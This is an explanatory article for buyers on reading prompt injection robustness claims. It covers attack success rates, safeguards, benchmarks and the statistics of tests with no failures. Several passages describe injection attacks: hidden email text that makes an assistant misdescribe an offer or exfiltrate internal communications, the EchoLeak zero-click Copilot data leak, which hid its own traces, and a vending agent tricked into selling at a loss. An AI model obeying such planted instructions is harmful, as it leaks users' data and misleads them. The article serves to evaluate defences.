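# How buyers should read prompt injection robustness claims when no failure is acceptable

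## What is a prompt injection robustness claim?

A prompt injection robustness claim is a statement about how well an AI product resists text that an attacker writes to take control of it. The claim is usually based on a test in which researchers send the product a set of attacks and publish the percentage that work, often alongside the figure for a rival product or an older version.

Prompt injection is text that gets an AI model to follow an attacker's instructions. How much damage it does depends on what the model can do. A chatbot that only writes replies can mislead the person reading them. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks using tools such as a browser, email or a command line, so it can send messages, delete files or run programs. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that the worst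 case is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools.

### Instructions and data in one stream

These products run on large language models, which predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. The company that builds the product writes standing instructions for the model in ordinary language, called the system prompt. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* explains that the software then adds the user's input to the system prompt and feeds both to the model as a single command. Both parts are plain text, so the model cannot tell them apart by type. The emails, web pages and files that an agent opens become part of the same input.

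Programmers have largely solved SQL injection, a similar problem in older software, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. They did this by writing queries that keep commands and input separate, so that the database engine can never treat input as a command. David C argues that language models can't have such a barrier, because they only predict the next token and have no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Developers can train a model to prioritize instructions over data that looks like instructions, or they can mark which text is data. Both methods help, but neither creates that barrier, and David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed.

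Suppose an office manager asks an AI assistant to summarise an email from a caterer. The email shows a menu and a price. Below them, in white text on a white background, the caterer has added a line telling any AI assistant to describe this as the cheapest offer. The manager can't see that line, but the model receives it with the manager's request and the menu as one run of text. If the model then describes the offer as the cheapest, the injection has worked, even though the manager made no mistake and the caterer never had access to the assistant.

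A flattering summary does no serious harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 gives a higher-stakes version of the same example, in which the hidden text tells the agent to send out all recent internal communications. Both attacks work the same way, but the second agent has access to more data and a way to send it somewhere.

Both emails are examples of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker's text arrives in content that the model reads while doing a task. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre defines direct prompt injection as the attacker typing instructions into the chat or input field. Jailbreaking is a related term for attempts to get a model past its own safety rules. US government researchers often call indirect prompt injection "agent hijacking", and it is the kind that matters most to a company whose agent reads material from outsiders.

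A low figure for direct attacks is weak evidence about indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers results that OpenAI published in August 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol. About 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded, compared with an average of 3.77% in the indirect tests. The tests may have differed in other ways, so the route of attack may not explain the whole gap, but the direct figure alone would badly mislead a buyer who wants an agent to read incoming mail.

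### EchoLeak

EchoLeak is a confirmed case of indirect injection in an ordinary office product. The security startup Aim Security disclosed and named the flaw in June 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Word, Excel, Outlook, PowerPoint and Teams. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reported the details from an interview with Aim's cofounder, Adir Gruss.

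An attacker would send the victim an innocent-looking email containing hidden instructions for Copilot, which scanned the victim's mail in the background. Without the victim clicking on anything, Copilot would read the email, follow the instructions and extract sensitive data from internal files, including emails, spreadsheets and chats. It would then hide where the instructions had come from so that the victim could not trace the attack.

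Aim's researchers spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot and found the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found more problems in May, and took about five months in all, which Gruss called very slow for this kind of flaw. Copilot already had protections against such attacks, but Gruss said Microsoft had tried to block them at several points and failed. Aim sells protection for AI agents, so it is reasonable to be somewhat skeptical of its founder's more alarming remarks, but the flaw itself is not in dispute.

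There is no public sign that anyone used EchoLeak against a real victim. Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* cites the company's disclosure that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. The flaw's entry in a public vulnerability database (CVE-2025-32711; GCVE, 2025) includes an assessment from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that lists exploitation as "none". That assessment dates from three days after the disclosure. Customers would also probably have struggled to notice an attack that hid its own traces, so the assurance rests mostly on what Microsoft could see.

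Microsoft scored the same entry 9.3 out of 10 for severity, which counts as critical, while the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) scored it 7.5, which counts as high. Such scores reflect how easy an attack is and how much harm it can do, but not how often it will happen. A robustness figure, by contrast, measures how often attacks worked in a test and usually leaves out how much harm a successful attack would do to the buyer.

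### Reading the terms in a published figure

The usual figure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal. If 20 of 1,000 attempts get the agent to do what the attacker wanted, the rate is 2% per attempt. Some publishers count test scenarios or whole series of attempts instead. Whatever the unit, the rate describes results in a test, not the probability of a breach in real use. TechRepublic makes this point about OpenAI's percentages, which measure success in the company's evaluation environments.

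Rates also depend heavily on the surface, the setting where an agent meets untrusted content: coding, browsing, computer use (where the agent operates a screen as a person would) or tool calls. VentureBeat gives an example from February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the same model operated a graphical interface without added protection, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and an attacker with 200 attempts got through 78.6% of the time. A seller could truthfully quote 0% for this model, but a buyer who planned to have it operate a desktop would learn almost nothing from that figure.

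The added protection, called a safeguard, is a layer outside the model, such as a classifier, that flags suspect content or blocks suspect actions. Anthropic describes two in its own products. One inspects what a tool returns, such as the text of a web page, before the model acts on it. The other, which only some products offer, blocks potentially dangerous actions before they take effect. Safeguards can change a figure a great deal. In browser tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with its old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

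A buyer therefore needs to know which configuration produced the number, and whether the product on offer uses the same one. The British government's guidance *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, warns that tests and safeguards rarely carry over fully from one model version or vendor to another. A company that uses the same model through a different supplier's software cannot assume that the 1.4% figure applies.

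Developers usually publish these results in a system card, a document that accompanies a model's release and describes the model's capabilities, its safeguards and the developer's reasons for releasing it. The card for Claude Opus 5 is more than 190 pages long, and only a few of those pages cover prompt injection.

### Who publishes the figures

Model developers are the most visible publishers of robustness claims, and they have an obvious interest in low attack success rates, while sellers of security products have an interest in high ones. *FrontierBreach*, published by the AI security and vendor risk company PromptArmor, ranks 22 models on simulated office tasks. Its attack success rates run from 2.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for xAI's Grok 4.5, and PromptArmor advertises the test partly by how often its attacks succeed. These interests affect which tests a publisher chooses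 to run and which results it puts first, but they don't make either kind of figure false.

Academic researchers build benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks and attacks that anyone can run. One is AgentDojo, an open framework for testing agents against hijacking. Government institutes also use and extend this work. Staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, added attacks to AgentDojo that involved stealing a user's files in bulk and sending personalised phishing emails, and NIST reports that these attacks frequently succeeded. Public benchmarks become less useful over time, however. Anthropic states that its models have saturated most of them, meaning that too few attacks still work for the benchmarks to distinguish one model from another.

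Institutes also run tests with partners. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest hosted by the security company Gray Swan. CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and several developers helped analyse the results. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. Gray Swan later worked with the same two institutes and with developers on a new set of scenarios, and Anthropic now reports results on these in its system card. A figure published by a developer may therefore come from a test that a government body helped to build, so the publisher's name is only a rough guide to how independent the test was.

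Results for a single model can differ widely. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own indirect tests gave the 3.77% above. Anthropic, testing it as a competitor's model on the Gray Swan scenarios, found that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. PromptArmor's figure is 33.3%. These numbers do not contradict each other, because the three publishers used different attacks and tasks and counted different things. But a buyer who saw only one of them would get a very different impression of the product depending on which one it was.

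### Relative claims and absolute risk

Many of the statements that reach buyers are relative claims, which present a product as more robust than a rival, a predecessor or a human reviewer. Some are informal, as when Anthropic's Boris Cherny called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Others include numbers, as when Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts at the Gray Swan scenarios succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against its predecessor and 16.5% against the most robust model from another company.

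Governments make relative claims too. The main hijacking result in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* is that agents built on the most secure model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were on average 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow malicious instructions. The announcement doesn't give the underlying rates, which could be 12% and 1%, or 60% and 5%. A buyer might tolerate the better product at 1% but reject it at 5%.

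The buyer needs to know the absolute risk, which is the expected number or the probability of successful attacks in its own deployment over a stated period. For example, a sales brochure might describe a product as "half as likely to be hijacked as its rival", while the buyer's own security analyst expects three hijackings a year. Both can be true. If 1,500 malicious emails a year reach the agent and 0.2% of them succeed, the expected number is three, and a rival with a rate of 0.4% would suffer six. If 15,000 such emails arrive, the expected numbers rise to 30 and 60, but the brochure's claim is still true.

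The brochure does not contain the information a buyer needs to infer the second sentence from the first. The buyer has to know the actual rate behind the comparison, estimate how many attacks will arrive, and judge whether the attacks in the test resemble the ones it will face. Of these, a publisher can simply supply only the rate.

Security teams are natural readers of the published figures, and NIST expects comparisons between models to help users decide which one to adopt. A relative claim is useful for that choice if the test was fair. The risk owner, the person in the buying organisation who answers for the loss if an attack succeeds, decides whether to deploy any agent at all. If a single leak of client files would be intolerable, three hijackings a year is too many, even if a rival product would have had six. David C advises people in that position to expect some risk to remain whatever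 product they buy, and says that a system that cannot tolerate this risk may be a poor use for a language model.

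## What do published attack success rates count?

An attack success rate is a fraction, and the publisher decides what the numerator and denominator count. The publisher can count single attempts or whole scenarios, and can test the agent in a code editor or a browser, with safeguards on or off. The publisher also chooses where the attacks come from and what an attack must achieve to count as a success. For Claude Opus 5 without safeguards, the published figure ranges from 0.2% to 32.5% depending on the other choices.

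The Opus 5 system card of July 2026 is a good document to practise on because Anthropic reports results in several of these units side by side. Anthropic has since announced newer models, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026). Anyone buying Fable 5.2 needs the figures for that model, but can read them in the same way.

### Coding

To test Opus 5 as a coding agent, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attack tool from Gray Swan. Shade's AI agents search for injections that work, and improve through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and help from human testers. Anthropic first used Shade to develop attacks against a set of earlier models in 40 scenarios. It then ran Shade against Opus 5 in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. These were therefore transferred attacks, meaning they were developed against one model and then tried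 on another.

That makes 8,000 attempts, of which 0.56%, or about 45, succeeded. The successes fell in 13 of the 40 scenarios, so the scenario-level rate (the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded) was 32.5%.

Both figures accurately describe the same 8,000 attempts. The 0.56% is the better guide for a buyer who expects each attacker to try once, while the 32.5% is closer to the situation of a buyer facing a patient attacker who can keep sending variations. The 32.5% also depends on the number of attempts per scenario. With 20 instead of 200, Shade would probably have broken fewer than 13 scenarios, so a scenario-level rate means little unless the number of attempts is reported with it.

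Anthropic repeated the test after turning on probes, its safeguard for inspecting tool results. The attempt-level rate fell to 0.18% and the number of broken scenarios fell to 4 of 40, each a drop of roughly two thirds.

The attempt-level rate and the number of broken scenarios can move in opposite directions. For Claude Mythos 5, a more restricted model in the same table, the probes lowered the attempt-level rate from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. The probes probably didn't create new vulnerabilities. When only a few dozen attempts succeed, chance strongly affects which scenarios they fall in. Still, a seller could call the result an improvement and a rival could call it a deterioration, both quoting the card correctly.

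The figures above are for Opus 5 with extended thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. Without it, Opus 5 did slightly better in coding, where attacks succeeded in 0.41% of attempts and 8 of 40 scenarios. Its predecessor, Opus 4.8, did much worse without it, with attacks succeeding in 17.44% of attempts compared with 7.03%. Customers who turn thinking off to save time or money can't assume that the published rate still applies.

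### Computer use and browsing

The computer use test had 14 scenarios with 200 attempts at each. Anthropic again used Shade, but this time the attacker optimized its attacks directly against the test cases. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.54% of attempts, almost exactly the same rate as in coding.

All of the roughly 15 successes behind that rate came from a single scenario, where the attacker succeeded in about 7.5% of attempts. It never succeeded in the other 13 scenarios. A buyer whose work resembles the weak scenario would face about fourteen times the headline rate, but Anthropic does not say which scenario it was.

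With probes on, the rate fell to 0.25%, but attacks still succeeded in one of the 14 scenarios, the same number as without probes. Without extended thinking, the probes seemed to raise the rate slightly, from 0.39% to 0.43%. Anthropic points out that this is one extra success in 2,800 attempts, which is indistinguishable from noise.

Anthropic built its own browsing test, with 129 environments that it kept out of the model's training. The attacks come from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. Each scenario gets 10 attempts. The model receives the attack in a screenshot or in the text of a page, and a program inside the environment checks whether the injection worked.

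Anthropic also selected environments in which the model always sees the attack. This is sensible, because an attack the model never reads doesn't test its resistance. But as a result, the browser rate applies only to malicious content that the agent opens. A buyer who multiplies that rate by the number of malicious pages that might exist on the sites the agent visits will overestimate the risk.

Without safeguards, 3.70% of the browser attack attempts succeeded, about 48 of 1,290, and they broke 11 of the 129 scenarios, or 8.5%. Browsing therefore looks more than six times as dangerous as coding when measured by attempts, but coding looks almost four times as dangerous when measured by scenarios. Much of the reversal probably comes from the number of attempts per scenario, which was 200 for coding and 10 for browsing. More than four in ten attempts worked in the 11 broken browser scenarios,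 so an attacker who found a weak spot could expect to use it again, but fewer than 2% worked in the 13 broken coding scenarios, so the attacker had to keep trying.

Auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards for browsing, combines the probes with a classifier that blocks actions. With auto mode on, no attempt succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios.

Anthropic ran the browser test in Claude Cowork, one of the products in which its models can use a browser, and notes that Cowork's probes are always on. No Cowork customer therefore has the configuration without safeguards that produced the 3.70% rate. The 0% rate comes from the safest configuration available. The card gives no browser figure for customers who use Cowork without auto mode and so have only the probes. Their true rate is presumably between 0% and 3.70%, which is a wide range if a single success would be unacceptable.

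Both kinds of test favor the attacker in some ways, so the published rates could overstate what an ordinary attacker would achieve. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts are more likely to be noticed.

### The Gray Swan benchmark

Anthropic's other main figure comes from the benchmark that grew out of Gray Swan's public hijacking contest. *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the contest. Staff of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic co-wrote the paper, so the companies whose models people compare on the benchmark helped produce the research behind it.

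The Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark uses 28 new scenarios in coding, computer use and tool use. Participants looked for injections that made leading models take harmful, irreversible actions. Anthropic then removed duplicates and selected 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models.

This is a static test, which replays a fixed set of attacks written before the testers saw the system under test. Keeping only attacks that work on several models makes the set harder than a random sample of what people tried, so the resulting rate is not a typical case. It is not a worst case either, because nobody revised the attacks after seeing how Opus 5 responded, and a determined attacker might bring harder ones.

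A published attack success rate is the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once within k attempts. For Opus 5, it is 0.2% within one attempt and 2.0% within 15, so a publisher can quote a smaller or a more cautious number by choosing k. The 0.2% figure also rests on only about two successes in 1,130 attacks, if Anthropic ran each attack once.

Anthropic also tested the models in different configurations. It tested its own models without additional safeguards, and other companies' models through their public services, which may include such safeguards. It warns that the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is not directly comparable, because contestants had attacked that model while developing the attacks.

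Results reported under the same benchmark name can come from different sets of attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, also contains IPI results, but OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from two rounds of the contest. On that set, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded within 15 attempts 27.0% of the time. On Anthropic's 1,130 attacks, the same model's figure was 20.0%. The larger set may contain stronger attacks, and the two companies may have tested slightly different versions or configurations, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean the model got worse. OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards enabled, is 8.5%, which is not directly comparable to Opus 5's 2.0% because the tests were different.

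### Who wrote the attacks

An OpenAI experiment shows how much the attacker matters. The company built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and tested it against an older model, GPT-5.1, in an internal copy of the contest environment. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, while human red-teamers succeeded in 13% of the same scenarios against the same model. Part of the gap could reflect effort, since a machine can try many more variations than a person, but a buyer who saw only the human result would have thought GPT-5.1 far more robust than it was.

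Even a test with a strong attacker can make a model look more robust than it is if the model was trained against that attacker. TechRepublic reports that OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to improve GPT-5.6's defences, then published low failure rates for that model on attacks that GPT-Red also generated. OpenAI took the same approach with GPT-6 Astra. In its jailbreak tests for Astra, it took half of the fixed prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data, to see whether the model's resistance carried over. It describes no such split for the prompt injection tests. The contest attacks provide a separate check, and their results were less reassuring.

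Averages over many kinds of attack also hide how often the best one works, and attackers who know which one that is have no reason to use a mix. One of GPT-Red's techniques, which OpenAI calls Fake Chain-of-Thought, worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic. That is a large improvement, but the new rate could still be well above the averages OpenAI published for Sol.

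### What the attacker has to achieve

Publishers also define success differently. In the IPI benchmark, an injection counts only if it causes an irreversible harmful action: leaking private data, destroying data, compromising a system or making an unintended payment. The flattering summary of the caterer's offer would not count, even though the hidden text would have worked as its author intended. OpenAI describes the attacks in its internal indirect tests more broadly, as attempts to redirect an agent beyond what the user asked for.

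For the same behaviour, a broad definition tends to give a higher rate than a narrow one. The narrow definition is more useful to a buyer worried about losing client files, provided the publisher's list of harms includes that loss. A bank might care most about payments, and a law firm about confidential documents, but neither can tell from a combined rate how much of it comes from the harm they care about.

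An attack success rate doesn't measure harm, so a trivial success and a serious one can raise it by the same amount. TechRepublic reports that in OpenAI's trial with Vendy, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office, GPT-Red got Vendy to lower prices, sell an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. All three are successful attacks, but the shop owner would rank their harm very differently.

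### OpenAI's robustness scores

OpenAI often reports the share of attacks that its model resisted, so a higher number is better. To turn such a score into a failure rate, subtract it from 100%:

failure rate = 100% − robustness score

OpenAI reports that the score on indirect attacks rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra. The failure rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about one eighteenth of what it was. The failure rate is more useful to a risk owner than the score, since only failures can cause a loss.

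The conversion also shows how much products with similar names can differ. In October, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card for two smaller models of the same generation. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% on indirect attacks. That is a failure rate of 2.87%, almost fourteen times Astra's if OpenAI used the same test for both, even though 99.79% and 97.13% both look like high scores. On direct attacks, the two models have the same score, 99.99%.

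OpenAI averages its results "per defender query", which apparently means each request that the tests put to the model under attack. That makes the 0.21% similar to Anthropic's attempt-level rate, and it doesn't show how many scenarios had at least one successful attack. The failures could be spread thinly across the whole test, or they could all come from one kind of task in which the model fails nearly every time. The second possibility is realistic, since every successful attack in Anthropic's computer use result came from one scenario of 14.

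Identical failure rates can also come from very different tests. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5, an earlier model, a robustness score of 0.963, which VentureBeat describes as a score against known attacks on one surface. That score converts to a failure rate of 3.7%, the same as Opus 5's rate in the browser test. But Anthropic's figure comes from professional red-teamers who had 10 attempts in each of 129 browser environments. The match is a coincidence, and listing both rates in a spreadsheet under "attack success rate" would make the two models look equally robust.

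OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17, so the 0.21% rate is for an earlier release. A buyer offered GPT-6.2 should ask for the corresponding rate, the unit it counts and the number of attempts.

### What Google and Meta publish

In *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, Google's researchers first use automated optimization to make each injection as strong as they can, because weak attacks reveal little. In one method, an attacking model generates an injection, and the system under attack returns a probability score that shows how promising it is. Few real attackers would have access to such scores, which makes this a demanding test.

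The researchers then try the finished injection on a varied set of conversations that the attacker has not seen. To succeed, it has to extract sensitive information about the user from whichever conversation it appears in. Google says this is harder than getting the system to misbehave in some general way. A buyer could learn about data theft from this test's success rate, but very little about an agent that deletes files or sends money.

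*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes a set of adaptive attacks that Google's security researchers run continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. In May 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said that training Gemini on realistic injections had significantly improved its ability to ignore them and had lowered the attack success rate. A buyer can't use that claim alone because it is relative.

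VentureBeat found that neither Google nor Meta put an attack success rate in their model cards, and that Google's card for Gemini 3 discusses prompt injection under mitigations. Attack success rates for these companies' models therefore tend to come from other organizations. For example, PromptArmor reported 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and Anthropic measured 16.5% within 15 attempts for Meta's Muse Spark on the IPI benchmark.

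Outside testing has advantages, but here one tester sells security services and the other sells a competing model. A company that publishes no attack success rate avoids the awkward comparisons that Anthropic and OpenAI invite by publishing theirs. A missing rate is not evidence that a model is weak, but it leaves the buyer to ask the supplier for the information or test the product.

### When a benchmark wears out

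Before the IPI benchmark, Anthropic reported results on one called Agent Red Teaming. It replaced that test with a new prompt injection benchmark in the Claude Sonnet 5 card, after its models had scored at or near the best possible result for several releases. The new benchmark has more varied and realistic scenarios, includes computer use, and shows differences after fewer attempts.

OpenAI has done the same. It tested GPT-5.2 against what it called "known prompt injection attacks". By GPT-6 Astra, it had dropped two older evaluations, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", because recent models had saturated them.

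Retiring a test that has become too easy is good practice, but results from the old and new tests can't be compared directly. A better model may have a higher published attack success rate because it faced a harder test. A buyer who compares that rate with an older model's near-perfect result on the retired test could wrongly conclude that the older model is safer.

OpenAI's scores for GPT-5.5 and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, can't be compared directly because they come from different tests. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 at its release and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.23%, but OpenAI introduced the GPT-Red evaluations with GPT-5.6, so the similarity is accidental. The two models may well be about equally robust, but the evidence for that is Anthropic's run of both on the same set of attacks, the IPI benchmark, where the results were 20.8% and 20.0% within 15 attempts.

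Running older models on the new test makes results comparable over time, and both companies do this in their latest comparisons. On the IPI benchmark, for example, attacks succeeded within one attempt 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.2% of the time against Opus 5. OpenAI adds that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the figures it published at launch. The safest comparison over time is therefore between figures in the same table. If a supplier's only figure comes from a retired benchmark, a buyer should ask for a new result.

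### One model, several rates

All of the figures below are for Claude Opus 5 with extended thinking.

| Test | Safeguards | Success rate per attempt | At least one success | Attempts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | None | 0.56% | 13 of 40 scenarios (32.5%) | 200 per scenario |
| Coding | Probes | 0.18% | 4 of 40 scenarios (10%) | 200 per scenario |
| Computer use | None | 0.54% | 1 of 14 scenarios (7.1%) | 200 per scenario |
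| Computer use | Probes | 0.25% | 1 of 14 scenarios (7.1%) | 200 per scenario |
| Browsing | None | 3.70% | 11 of 129 scenarios (8.5%) | 10 per scenario |
| Browsing | Auto mode | 0% | 0 of 129 scenarios (0%) | 10 per scenario |
| Gray Swan IPI benchmark | None | 0.2% | 2.0% (estimated probability) | 15 |

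## How much does a test with no successful attack prove?

In Anthropic's browsing test of Opus 5 with auto mode on, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, which is the result a buyer who can't accept a failure would hope to see. The Decoder called it a big deal, given OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved. A buyer can calculate roughly how much such a result proves. It depends mainly on how many separate things the testers tried, which is often far fewer than the number of attempts.

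### The Trajectory Labs test

In August 2026, Anthropic reported another test in which no attack succeeded. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the test, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. The firm tested the versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that were public on July 17. It used 72 indirect injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one 10 times. An attack counted as successful if it would have led to irreversible harm in real use, such as a leak of sensitive data or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

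The test has two strengths. Anthropic could not tune its safeguards to scenarios it had never seen, and some of the same attacks worked against a rival's product. But these were transferred attacks, optimized against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody in this test looked for weaknesses specific to Opus 5.

The zero is also weaker evidence for auto mode than it looks. Even without additional safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it comes to about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. If the attempts were independent, a safeguard that did nothing would still have had about a one in seven chance of zero successes. The browser test is better evidence for auto mode, although it is Anthropic's own, because the safeguards there had about 48 otherwise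 successful attempts to stop.

### The rule of three

Winkler, Smith and Fryback point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that the standard formula for the margin of error fails when the observed count is zero. It calculates the margin from the observed rate, so a test with no successful attacks gets a margin of zero. The alternative is to ask how high the true success rate could be before a result of zero would be surprising.

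Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent. One attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Statisticians conventionally treat a result as surprising if it had at most a 5% chance of happening, so the highest rate compatible with a clean test is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

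p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if 720 independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is 3/720, or about 0.42%. If the true rate were 0.42%, a test of this size would still find no successful attack 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 0.42%, because that probability also depends on what the buyer had reason to believe before the test.

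Doctors have the same problem when they estimate the risk of an operation from a series with no deaths. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole procedures. The paper gives the rule for series of more than 30 patients. For smaller series the approximation is too rough, and solving the equation exactly is better.

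The bound is deliberately pessimistic, so buyers should not use it as a best estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when people combine several such figures. A buyer who adds the upper bounds for email, browsing and coding will get a total more cautious than the 95% label suggests. If a risk owner finds a 5% chance of being misled too high, replacing the 3 in the rule with 4.6 lowers it to 1%.

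### Ten runs of the same scenario

The 0.42% bound assumes 720 independent attempts, but Trajectory Labs had 72 scenarios, and the task and the attack stay much the same across runs of each scenario. Repeating a scenario is useful because a model's responses vary, and an attack that works one time in five could easily fail on its first try. But if the model reliably recognizes a particular trick, later runs will probably go like the first, so ten runs are only slightly more informative than one.

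The results of Anthropic's browser test show this clustering. If the successful attacks against Opus 5 without safeguards had been spread randomly across the 129 scenarios, they would have broken about 40 of them instead of 11. Results on ordinary tasks can cluster just as much. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested office agents on 44 tasks under 33 combinations of model, software and instructions, with five runs of each. On two of the tasks, every model failed in every combination, so well over a hundred further runs of either one added almost nothing to the first few.

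In the extreme case, where all ten runs of a scenario always turn out the same way, the Trajectory Labs test contains only 72 independent observations. The upper bound is then about 4.1%, roughly ten times as high, and it now applies to the share of scenarios like these in which at least one of ten attempts would succeed.

The bound for single attempts probably lies between those extremes. If r is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, the 720 attempts are equivalent to roughly 720/(1 + 9r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, that is about 131 attempts, and the bound is about 2.3%. Testers can't measure the correlation from a test in which every run gave the same result, so they have to estimate it from other tests in which some attacks worked. Even 72 may be too high a count, because the attacks were all optimized against one model and may share a few techniques.

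A more careful report of zero failures includes an upper bound on the true rate. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether cutting off network access made an automatic grader reject code it had previously accepted. The grader rejected none of the 59 pieces of code that the change could have affected. If those pieces are independent, the paper's upper bound on the rejection rate is 4.95%. If the 25 tasks they came from are the real units, the upper bound on the share of tasks with a rejection is 11.29%. The paper left the other 222 of its 281 usable pieces of code out of this calculation because the network change made no difference to how the grader handled them. Including them would have given a meaningless bound of about 1%.

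The equivalent in an injection test is an attempt in which the agent never reads the malicious text. Anthropic's browser test excludes such cases, but Anthropic doesn't say in its announcement of the Trajectory Labs result whether the models read the attack every time. It would also be misleading for a seller to combine the three Claude models' results into 2,160 clean attempts and quote a bound of 0.14%, because all three models faced the same 72 scenarios.

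The table applies the exact formula to both of Anthropic's zeros for Opus 5.

| Clean test | Unit counted | Clean results | Upper bound (95%) | Upper bound (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | Attempts | 720 | 0.42% | 0.64% |
| Trajectory Labs | Scenarios | 72 | 4.1% | 6.2% |
| Anthropic browser test | Attempts | 1,290 | 0.23% | 0.36% |
| Anthropic browser test | Scenarios | 129 | 2.3% | 3.5% |

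With auto mode on, one attack in the browser test got through against the previous model, Opus 4.8. The 95% upper bound for one broken scenario in 129 is about 3.6%, compared with 2.3% for none. The two results are much closer than they sound, and a single lucky attempt against the newer model could have made them the same.

### A claim of one in a million

A buyer who regards one successful attack as a disaster may want a success rate far below 1%. By the rule of three, testers need about 3,000 independent trials with no successful attack to support a claim that at most one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and about three million to support a claim of one in a million. If only separate scenarios count as independent trials, three million is about 42,000 times as many as Trajectory Labs used.

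Engineers faced the same statistical problem when aircraft began to rely on computers. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the usual requirement for civil airliners, fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one over 30 years. They argue that software might be this reliable, but nobody would know until it had been in use for a very long time.

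In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. They calculate that testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years. Testing remains impractical even if testers fix bugs along the way, because the common bugs show up first. Each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less.

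Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly. AI agents may partly qualify. If one run takes a minute, 100 copies of an agent could finish three million runs in about three weeks. It is harder to write three million attacks that really differ and to know that the checking program would detect every success. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar problem in conventional software in *Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on* (2011). Faster computers had made very long tests practical, but doubts about the test equipment and the rules for judging results then became the main limit on confidence.

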